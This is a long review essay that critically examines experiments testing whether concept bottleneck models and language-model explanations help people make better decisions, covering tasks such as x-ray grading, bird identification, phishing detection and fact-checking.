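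A concept's value may not mean what its name suggests. One way to train a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is to minimize the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is small, the value labelled "bone spur" in a model that grades x-rays can drift towards whatever helps predict the grade. Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model this way, and supplying the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that some recent CBMs bypass the concept bottleneck entirely.

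### Corrections by a simulated expert

Koh and colleagues imagined experts correcting these models during use, but in their tests a program made the corrections instead, replacing the detected concept values with those recorded in the dataset. On the x-rays, replacing two of the ten values cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours. It chose the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a better choice of which concepts to correct can reduce the error more than tenfold for the same number of corrections.

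The procedure assumes that the user always knows a concept's true value. Koh and colleagues call their bird results "optimistic" for this reason, and say that proving the benefit of a radiologist working with a concept bottleneck model would take careful studies with people.

To see how much the assumption matters, suppose a model gets 97 of 100 concept values right, about the rate for the bird models, and a user who would get 90 right overwrites every value they disagree with. On average, the user fixes 2.7 of the model's 3 errors and introduces 9.7 new ones. Users improve the list only if they are more reliable than the model on the values they change, which means leaving alone any value they aren't sure about.

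The bird labels gave the simulated user another advantage. To remove noise, Koh and colleagues assigned concepts to whole species by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. The "true" value therefore depended on the species, so each correction revealed some information about the correct answer. The program changed only attributes of visible body parts, but a real user would have to judge those attributes from the individual photograph.

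Even a user who supplies every concept value correctly may not need the model. Radiologists grade arthritis directly from features such as bone spurs, so a radiologist who could supply all ten values could probably grade the x-ray herself. The experiment compared the corrected model only with the uncorrected one, not with an unaided radiologist. The potential benefit is clearer for bird identification, because many people can see a striped chest without knowing which sparrows have one.

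Later papers use much the same test. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) plots how accuracy rises as a program inserts true concept values. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that classifies an image from a caption, and tests what it calls "human intervention" without any people. The researchers took images from the 20 classes that the model misclassified most often and added the correct class's top-ranked concept to each caption, which raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. But choosing that concept requires knowing the correct class, and a person who knew it would not need the model's answer.

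### What people think of concept explanations

People tend to like concept explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite interviews with users of the Merlin bird app as evidence that people prefer such explanations to heatmaps and examples because concept explanations resemble human reasoning, but the interviewees did not have to catch the app's mistakes.

Newer surveys have similar limits. *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (2024) describes one survey that showed 50 people pairs of images representing a concept, and another that asked 19 machine-learning engineers whether the explanations were useful. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports 39 responses to a survey that asked people whether they agreed with statements about concept explanations. That survey used only images that the models had classified correctly, so it could not show how people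 respond to wrong advice.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) proposes an automated readability score and reports that it correlates highly with human evaluations, so the score is a reasonable substitute for asking people whether a concept is readable. Using it to predict how well people decide would also require evidence that they decide better with concepts they find readable. The experiments with food photographs showed that preferences and decisions can easily diverge.

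### Eight, sixteen or thirty-two concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well 125 crowd workers could predict a model's choices. Each person saw ten photographs of scenes and guessed which of four possible scenes the model had chosen for each one. Three groups first went through a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked whether each was present, while the screen updated the scores for the four scenes. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene.

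| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognized | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model outputs predicted | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

Random guessing would have predicted 25% of the outputs correctly, so both kinds of explanation conveyed something about the model. Concepts did little or no better than examples and took longer. With about 31 people per group and widely varying individual scores, the shortest list's 4.8-point lead could easily be chance, and a true advantage of ten points could have gone undetected.

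For the concept groups, the researchers computed the predictions from the concepts people had marked. They had selected photographs for which the correct concepts always gave the model's actual output, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points therefore came from mistakes in recognizing concepts, which a simulated expert never makes. Results for scenes may not carry over to birds or x-rays, and trained users may recognize far more concepts, but it is risky to assume perfect recognition when lay people overlook more than a quarter of the concepts on a list of eight.

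After seeing how often explanations of each length matched the model, participants also chose how many concepts they would want. Eight concepts were the choice of 28%, while 33% chose sixteen, 21% thirty-two and only 6% sixty-four. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32. Predictions were about equally accurate with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, so the reasons for this limit are participants' preferences, the time they took and how well they recognised concepts. Koh's bird model uses 112 concepts, well above the limit. Bogani and colleagues used six, partly because of this study.

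As in other prediction tests, participants had to study the explanation and had no reason to ask whether the model was right. The result would carry over to decisions only if people checked the concepts voluntarily and treated a mismatch as a reason to doubt the advice.

*ConSim* (2025) reports prediction tests of concept explanations in which language models replace human participants. This makes it easier to compare many methods, but requires assuming that language models use explanations as people would.

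### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Some models reach the right answer for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. A network might learn to grade x-rays from a hospital's tag in the corner if that hospital treats more serious cases. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such faults. They trained faulty models by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

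TCAV could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it could not reliably detect reliance on the blur even then. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the concept scores of faulty and normal models, since a test for "bone density" would not be expected to reveal reliance on hospital tags.

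The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), for two of the three kinds of explanation and for the group that saw no explanation.

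| | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, with warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people with both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. This is the most encouraging result for concept-based explanations in any of these studies, because people with heatmaps did not reject the model even when warned. The abstract's description of the methods as "ineffective" without a warning is a little harsh, since people who saw heatmaps or TCAV were less keen on the faulty model than those who saw no explanation. But they were only lukewarm about it, and a reviewer with that view may still approve the model.

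*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may expose unknown faults. It proposes an automated way to compare how well explanation methods do this. The score can show that an explanation contains a clue to a fault, but people still have to notice it.

Rejecting a faulty model is also different from judging a single case. To make better decisions about individual dogs, people would have to recognize which of the model's answers the fault had affected and know the breed themselves.

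A CBM might prevent some of these faults, because its answer can't depend directly on anything outside the concept list. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, for training and changing the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the CBMs misidentified 48% to 50%. The CBMs got about 7% of concept values wrong, roughly twice as many as on the original photographs, so the change probably affected concept detection too. A user might notice those errors, but the experiment had no human participants.

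### When people see the fault and don't mind

Some methods show a concept through images instead of naming it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) studied whether people draw the right conclusion from such images. Their 59 participants saw photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Five further images showed situations that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI seemed to be using the background, which has nothing to do with danger.

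Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied across the images |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rightly gave higher ratings when the AI seemed to use distance, direction and action. But they did not give lower ratings when it seemed to use the background (p = 0.10), even though an introductory video had warned them that overly similar images could mean the AI would fail on new ones. Forty participants rated the same and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background and only five preferred varied ones. When the images showed the wrong distance, participants rated the AI higher if the background was repeated.

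Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged whether the features in the images mattered for danger, which is an easier question than what the AI had learned, and ignored the background because it did not affect the danger. In an earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), people rated an AI equally low whether its concept images showed a sensible generalization, such as various activities on the tracks, or consistently showed the wrong activity.

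The rating question may have contributed to this result. Participants were asked how well the AI did its job, so they could reasonably give it credit for a correct verdict even if they would hesitate to install it at another railway. They never had to decide whether to install it, and they were novices, not railway safety experts. The study therefore doesn't establish that concept images lead to worse decisions, but it does undermine the assumption that people will object to a fault once an explanation makes it visible.

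### How many methods have faced a decision test

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on CBMs, 2 of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025. It lists explanations, corrections and easier debugging as the main advantages of CBMs, but it classifies the models by their components and training, not by whether anyone tested these advantages with users. Poeta and colleagues survey concept-based methods published between 2017 and July 2023, and they include human evaluation as one form of assessment. Bogani and colleagues cite this second survey when they call the evidence that concept-based explanations are effective "very limited".

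If CBM papers include user studies about as often as other machine-learning papers on explanation, only roughly 10 to 20 of the hundred or so papers surveyed by Knab and colleagues would have involved people, and fewer would have measured their decisions. Two recent exceptions are *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) and the work by Bogani and colleagues, in which participants could correct a CBM's concepts and researchers measured the accuracy of the participants' final answers.

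## Do concept bottleneck models improve joint decisions?

People who work with a concept bottleneck model (CBM) decide better than people who work alone, but no experiment has yet clearly shown that seeing or editing the concepts helps them more than the model's advice alone. The best evidence comes from two experiments with 705 participants, run by Bogani and colleagues. Earlier studies were much smaller and lacked some of the comparison groups needed to answer the question.

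### Games and skin photographs

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, used concepts to explain an AI's moves in two games, Connect 4 and Lunar Lander (where the player lands a spacecraft). In Connect 4, for example, the AI might recommend a column because it "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". The system matched explanations to moves instead of computing the moves from concepts, so it was not a CBM.

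Das and colleagues report that their explanations significantly improved people's play. Bogani and colleagues point out that people played unaided, then with help, then unaided again, and that the study measured improvement between the two unaided rounds. It therefore tested what people learned from the explanations, not how well they decided while they had them. Each condition had only 15 people, and none could edit the concepts.

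*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, describes the first experiments in which people made decisions with a CBM. In one, 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise each classified ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All saw the model's concepts and could edit them, and half also saw heatmaps. The clinicians were right on 78% of the photographs, and the model on 70%. But the study had no group that worked without AI, received only the model's advice, or saw the concepts without being able to edit them.

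In the other experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack. The CBM read the cards, predicted concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and recommended a move. Furby and colleagues counted a player's move as right if it matched a published strategy guide. They split the players into eight groups of 13. Four groups had an accurate model and four had a deliberately weakened one.

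| Players' accuracy | Accurate model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice with concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Across both models, showing the concepts improved accuracy (p = 0.042), but this was a one-tailed test, which can detect a change only in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give p ≈ 0.08. The accurate model was right on about 99% of moves in testing, so players would have done best by copying it. No group played entirely without AI. The only unaided measure is each player's first game, which lasted seven moves at most, and players had more practice by the later games.

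Some players could edit the concepts with sliders, but those who did were not significantly more accurate than the others. They agreed with the model on 87% of moves with edits and 77% without, but this measure counted a match with any answer the model gave during editing. Agreement with the model's original answer was 77% in both cases, so the increase may only mean that some players moved the sliders until the model agreed with them.

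### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues included the comparison groups that the earlier studies lacked. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people distinguished Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. The researchers expected the emails to be familiar to people but their concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", to be vague. They expected the bird species to be unfamiliar but their concepts, such as a striped chest, to be easy to check.

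They assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- no AI
- advice only
- advice with six concepts, shown as blue boxes if the model had detected them and grey boxes if not
- the same display, with boxes that people could click to change a concept and see whether the model's answer changed

Everyone judged ten items and received no feedback. The model was right on eight of the ten and wrong on two, one from each class. The researchers warned people with AI support that the system could make mistakes, and promised £5 to the five most accurate people in each condition.

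| Correct answers | No AI | Advice only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, all items | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds, all items | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On the emails, all three kinds of AI support were significantly better than no AI. On the birds, both versions with concepts were (p = 0.016 for concepts shown and 0.005 for editable ones), but advice alone was not (p = 0.512). The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

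Neither group with concepts was significantly more accurate than the advice-only group on either task, so the bird results don't show that concepts help more than plain advice. The p-value was 0.637 for editable concepts on the birds and 1 after correction for the other three comparisons.

These null results are fairly imprecise. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the effect of editable concepts, compared with advice only, between a loss of one percentage point and a gain of nine on the birds, and between a loss of two points and a gain of six on the emails. Concepts might therefore have a worthwhile effect that the experiments were too small to establish.

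### When the model was wrong

On the emails that the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the advice (p = 0.047). This is the only significant advantage over plain advice that Bogani and colleagues found without dropping participants after the fact. Each person saw only two wrong recommendations, so the difference is about a quarter of an email per person.

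There are reasons to doubt it. The group with editable concepts saw the same display and could do more with it, but was not significantly better than the advice-only group on these emails (p = 1). The advantage also did not appear on the birds:

| Correct answers on birds | No AI | Advice only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| AI wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

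The approximate figures, calculated from the published averages and the AI's 20% error rate, suggest that showing the concepts made people follow the advice more often, from about 77% of the time to 82%, without helping them notice errors. On the photographs that the model got wrong, people without AI did better than every group with it, although none of these differences was significant after correction.

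### The people who never clicked

Bogani and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that CBMs can improve accuracy over "non-interpretable AI support", meaning advice only, under certain conditions. For overall accuracy, their evidence is an analysis of the bird experiment that excludes 30 of the 86 people who could edit concepts, because those 30 never did. The remaining 56 were right on 86% of the birds, compared with 79% in the advice-only group (p = 0.049).

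Random assignment makes groups comparable only if everyone stays in them. People who click on boxes may also look at photographs more carefully. The advice-only group presumably contained just as many people who would never have clicked, but nobody could identify and remove them. The published averages imply that the 30 people who never clicked were right about 77% of the time. If similar people made up 35% of the advice-only group and scored 72% there, the rest of that group would have scored about 83%, and the editors' lead would shrink from seven points to three.

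Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the result, but think it unlikely to explain all of it, because removing the people who never clicked did not produce a comparable improvement in the email experiment. This is a reasonable check, but their supplementary tables weaken it. Removing those people raised the odds ratio for a correct answer, relative to advice only, from about 1.15 to 1.41 on the emails and from about 1.39 to 1.89 on the birds. The improvement was larger on the birds, but that task may also have separated attentive from inattentive people more sharply, since Bogani and colleagues suspect that it was less engaging.

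A fairer estimate is possible from the existing data. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients don't take the drug they were offered. They compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't, then divide the difference by the share who took it. Here the right comparison is between editable concepts and the same concepts without editing. If clickable boxes make no difference to someone who never clicks them, the effect of editing on the 65% who did it is

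(83 − 82) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The uncertainty is large, ranging from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 9. The same calculation gives zero for the emails. Settling the question would take a new experiment in which everyone practises with editable boxes before the researchers assign conditions. The researchers could then compare people who clicked during practice across all conditions.

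People were also right about birds more often when they edited a concept (88%) than when they didn't (79%). This comparison has a similar weakness, because people choose when to edit. Someone who notices that the model has missed an obvious striped chest may already know which sparrow it is. On the emails, accuracy was about the same with edits (82%) as without (83%).

In the bird experiment, Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9% in the email experiment. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without AI, 38 had advice only, 19 saw concepts and 9 could edit them. If the checks removed careless people, they removed more of them from the advice-only group than from the groups with concepts, which would make concepts look less useful than they are. But Bogani and colleagues suggest that people without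 AI may have overlooked the checks because they weren't used to reading text on that screen. They also stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, to fill the groups that had lost the most, though they report that the results were the same among those 400.

### Help from the instructions

The two groups that saw concepts also received information that the others did not. Before the bird task, everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the groups with concepts read a description of each feature, saw where on the bird to look for it, and learned which species it indicated. For instance, they read that a striped chest predicted a Savannah sparrow. Likewise, only these groups read in the email instructions that a warning about a security issue suggested fraud.

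This amounts to a short field guide, which could have improved people's answers even if the model's concept values had been useless. It was an excellent guide to the birds because the researchers had chosen six concepts that the dataset records differently for the two species. A person who remembers the instructions and correctly recognizes any one of these concepts, such as the stripes, can identify the bird without the model.

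The experiments can't separate the effect of the guide from the effect of showing users the concepts the model detected. Doing so would require another group that sees the guide and the model's advice but not the detected concepts. If this group did as well as the others, a developer could give users a printed list of features and keep an ordinary model.

### What corrections can achieve

In tests by Koh and colleagues, models became more accurate when a program replaced their concept values with the true ones. People's corrections have had less effect. Furby and colleagues found that edits usually made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers, except with the weakened Blackjack model. Only 29 of the 243 edits in Blackjack changed the recommended move, and 14 of the 93 edits by clinicians changed the diagnosis.

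Furby and colleagues classed about two thirds of the Blackjack edits as attempts to explore how the model worked, not as corrections. For example, some people moved a slider part of the way or changed the same concept several times. Exploration can teach people about the model, but it makes the average edit a poor guide to what a determined expert could do.

In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, people were more likely to change a concept's value if it was wrong, as the designers of CBMs intended. They changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones for birds, and 22% and 9% for emails. But wrong values are rarer. If one of the six concepts is wrong, these rates would on average fix 0.33 errors per bird and introduce 0.25 new ones. For each email, they would fix 0.22 and introduce 0.45. Some people may have clicked only to see what would happen, since the instructions invited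 them to, so these figures don't measure their considered judgement. Still, people's edits were far less accurate than those of the simulated expert, who corrects every error and introduces none.

The email model also had almost nothing to gain from better concept values. Replacing the values it detected with the dataset's own raised its accuracy on 1,000 test emails from 92.3% to 93%, according to the supplement. The same change raised the bird model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, which may explain why editing seemed more useful on the birds. Bogani and colleagues rightly emphasize that email concepts are open to interpretation, but even perfect agreement about them would hardly have improved the model's answers on ordinary emails.

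Two other experiments that Furby and colleagues review suggest that it matters who knows the true value of a concept. In one, people could edit what a recommender system had inferred about their interests, which they know better than anyone else, and its recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. In the other, people labelled images after either seeing a fixed prediction or choosing which parts of the image the model should look at. They scored 73.6% with the fixed prediction and 72.7% with the choice, so interacting with a model isn't useful by itself.

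### Confidence and trust

On the emails, confidence was about the same in all four conditions. On the birds, people with editable concepts were more confident than people without AI (medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, p = 0.025), but not significantly more confident than the advice-only group. Bogani and colleagues did not report whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence on the birds was justified.

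Overall trust did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI. But people who edited at least one concept were less likely than the advice-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice, with median ratings of 3.5 against 4 for the emails and 4 against 5 for the birds on a seven-point scale. Bogani and colleagues suggest that working with the concepts may have undermined trust, but people who already doubted the system may have been more inclined to edit its concepts. The system was right on 80% of the items and unaided novices on about 75%, so the lower agreement did not reflect better judgement.

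An exploratory analysis covered cases where the model identified the bird correctly but got some of its concepts wrong. Each extra concept error seemed to make people less likely to accept the right answer if they could only look at the concepts, but not if they could edit them (p = 0.042 for the difference). If this holds up, editing may be useful because it lets people find out that the error doesn't change the answer. The evidence is thin because no bird had more than two concept errors, and within each group the effect could easily have been zero.

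### Would people with a CBM beat the model?

People shown the concepts were right on 82% or 83% of the items, compared with 80% for the model and 73% to 76% for people without AI. These averages meet the definition of complementarity, but neither the paper nor its supplement tests whether people with AI support beat the model, and a three-point lead is less than a third of an item per person.

The lead also depends on how the researchers chose the emails. The model was right on 92.3% of the test emails but on only 80% of those in the experiment, because everyone had to see two errors. The published figures imply that people who saw concepts were right on about 87% of emails when the model was right, and they were right on 68% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same with the model's ordinary accuracy, their joint accuracy would be

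0.923 × 0.87 + 0.077 × 0.68 ≈ 0.855

This joint accuracy is nearly seven points below that of the model alone. At these rates of catching errors and rejecting right answers, people improve on the model's accuracy only if it is below about 84%. People who catch 68% of the errors of a model that is right 92.3% of the time could reject no more than 6% of its right answers if they are to match its accuracy. In the experiment, they rejected about 13%.

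The estimate probably understates how well people would do with ordinary email. About half of the emails in the experiment had been misjudged by at least one person in an earlier test, so people might reject good advice less often with ordinary email. The researchers had also removed senders' addresses, which often reveal phishing. The bird estimate needs no comparable adjustment, because the model's test accuracy of 81.4% was close to the 80% in the experiment.

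When a model is this accurate, it may be better to involve a person in only some cases. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses concept values to decide whether the model, a person or both together should handle a case. The experts were simulated by adding random errors to the correct labels, so the results don't show how people would share decisions with a CBM.

### When might concepts help?

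Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are more likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to recognize, and when people use the editing feature. All three are plausible, but the evidence for each is limited.

Concepts may help more when a task is harder. They seemed to help more on the birds, where people were less sure of themselves, giving the highest confidence rating to 12% of the birds and 25% of the emails. Yet people without AI were almost as accurate on the birds as on the emails (73% and 76%), so the tasks differed more in perceived than in actual difficulty. The researchers could test the idea better with their existing data by checking whether concepts helped more on the emails that people found hard in the earlier test.

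Two of the researchers labelled the concepts and initially agreed on 90% of the values for the birds but only 74% for the emails, which supports the claim that the bird concepts were more objective. But the significant advantage of concepts over plain advice when the model was wrong appeared with the less objective email concepts. The two tasks also differed in how much a corrected concept could improve the model's answer and in how many people the researchers excluded. With only two tasks, any of these differences could explain the results. An experiment could separate the effects of case difficulty and concept clarity by testing easy and hard cases with both clear and vague concepts.

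The third condition depends on the comparison that left out people who never clicked. It still points to a practical difficulty, because about a third of people in both experiments ignored the editing feature, as did more than half of the Blackjack players who had it. Requiring everyone to check each concept before answering would show whether editing causes better decisions, but would take more of their time.

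The tasks in both experiments had only two possible answers. In a task with 200 possible bird species, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one, so a CBM's updated answer could be much more useful. Bogani and colleagues note that such a task would usually also need more concepts, which would give people more to check.

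## What happens when a language model writes the explanation?

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from the concepts it displays. A language model generates both its answer and its reasons as text, with no similar guarantee that the answer depends on those reasons. The reasons can be fluent and relevant without describing how the model computed the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, therefore use "explanation" in its everyday sense, to mean details that support an answer, without assuming that those details show how the model reached it.

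Hendricks and colleagues' system wrote sentences with the same gap, but it could only describe birds. Current language models give reasons on almost any subject, usually without being asked.

### Reasons for either answer

A language model can also argue for an answer and then for its opposite. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 wrote one explanation supporting the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for games won, and another opposing it. The supporting explanation gave his rank as third, and the opposing one gave it as fifth, which is correct. Both named Wikipedia as their source, so someone who saw only the supporting explanation would have had a specific, confident and false reason to believe the claim.

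Sometimes one model explains another model's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), DeepSeek V3 explained DeepSeek R1's answers. V3 can't observe R1's internal computation, so its explanation is at best a good argument for R1's answer.

Even a model's explanation of its own answer may reveal little about its behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy over about 700 questions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though some of that increase may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

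An unfaithful explanation could still improve a decision, because a reader can check its argument whether or not the model used that argument to reach its answer. Researchers therefore have to measure an explanation's effect on decisions separately from its faithfulness.

### Convincing when wrong

Si and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023. Eighty people, split into five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group had no help, and another read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. A third read GPT-3.5's verdict with an explanation based on those passages. A fourth read explanations for both sides, and the fifth read the passages together with the third group's explanation.

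| Correct judgements | No help | Passages | Explanation | Both sides | Passages and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims GPT-3.5 got right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% without help. Explanations also cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to about one. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those with no help. Showing both sides removed most of that harm, but also much of the benefit on the other claims.

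No group saw GPT-3.5's verdict by itself, so the verdict may have misled people as much as the reasons did. Kim and colleagues separated the effects of answers and explanations. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions using responses prepared in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Some responses gave only an answer, and others added an explanation, clickable sources or both. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong answers.

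People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, and the contradictions arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's comments, with 40.7% of those who overcame a wrong explanation noticing a contradiction. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Massachusetts and his burial in New York. A model that contradicted itself less often would give people fewer of these clues but might not make fewer mistakes.

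### Law-school questions and picture puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of written explanations. Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten difficult LSAT questions and earned money for every correct answer. ChatGPT-5 recommended an answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six recommendations were right and four were wrong. The first group saw only the recommendations. The second also saw the probability the model gave each option, the third an explanation written by the model, and the fourth the human-written explanations from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

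| | Advice only | With probabilities | With human-written explanation | With model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and they beat the advice-only group by 24 percentage points. The figures in the table imply that 16 of those points came from accepting more right advice and 8 from correcting more wrong advice. Few explanations tested in experiments have improved both. But these students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

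The size of the gain depends partly on how poorly the advice-only group performed. Anyone who always copied the AI would have scored 60%. People given the model's explanations did beat the AI, but the experiment can't establish complementarity because it had no unaided group. The AI made only four wrong recommendations, so much depends on the particular wording of those four explanations. The paper reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting errors, so one is probably a copying mistake. The evidence for the accuracy gain is therefore firmer than the evidence for better error correction.

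Cohen and colleagues found no such advantage with picture puzzles, in which people work out which pattern of shapes completes a grid. The 100 students worked alone, with the AI's advice only, or with advice plus a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities. The AI was again right on six of ten puzzles. Students working alone got 24.6% right, while the groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of support.

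When the AI was wrong on a puzzle, students with written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those with probabilities. The differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). They are also hard to interpret because the answers with written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while those with probabilities came from a specialized puzzle-solving network, and one system's mistakes may have been more tempting than the other's.

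In a smaller study, 27 students answered such puzzles first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing a written explanation or a heatmap.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy, and the explanation raised only confidence. On puzzles where the student and the AI had first disagreed and the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

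Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written questions better than visual puzzles, where the solver has to translate words back into shapes. This is plausible, and an LSAT question also contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it. But the experiments also used different models, whose probabilities differed too. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong LSAT answer, so its probabilities were a poor warning of error. A proper test of the idea would use the same model and the same people on both tasks.

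### Reading the evidence instead

A person who has the documents behind an answer can check it without any explanation. The correlation of 0.425 between stated reliance and following advice comes from an experiment that offered both documents and explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims with the help of verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Some also saw reasons for the verdict, and others saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The model was right on half of the claims.

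| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the advice when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the advice when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Evidence documents opened | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong advice, but they led people to open fewer documents, which may have saved them some effort.

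These percentages don't measure joint accuracy, because participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true, but in early trials people answered by reading the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question and added a five-minute limit. A fact-checker with two short documents and enough time may not have needed the AI.

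People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more often (r = 0.26) and the evidence less often (r = −0.29), but both correlations were weak. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints the study, treats the trust questions as a measure of stated reliance. In its further analysis, people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they used the evidence and 64% when they didn't. Reading evidence may make people more critical, but people may also turn to it because they already have doubts. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations with trust don't show that people who used the evidence made better decisions.

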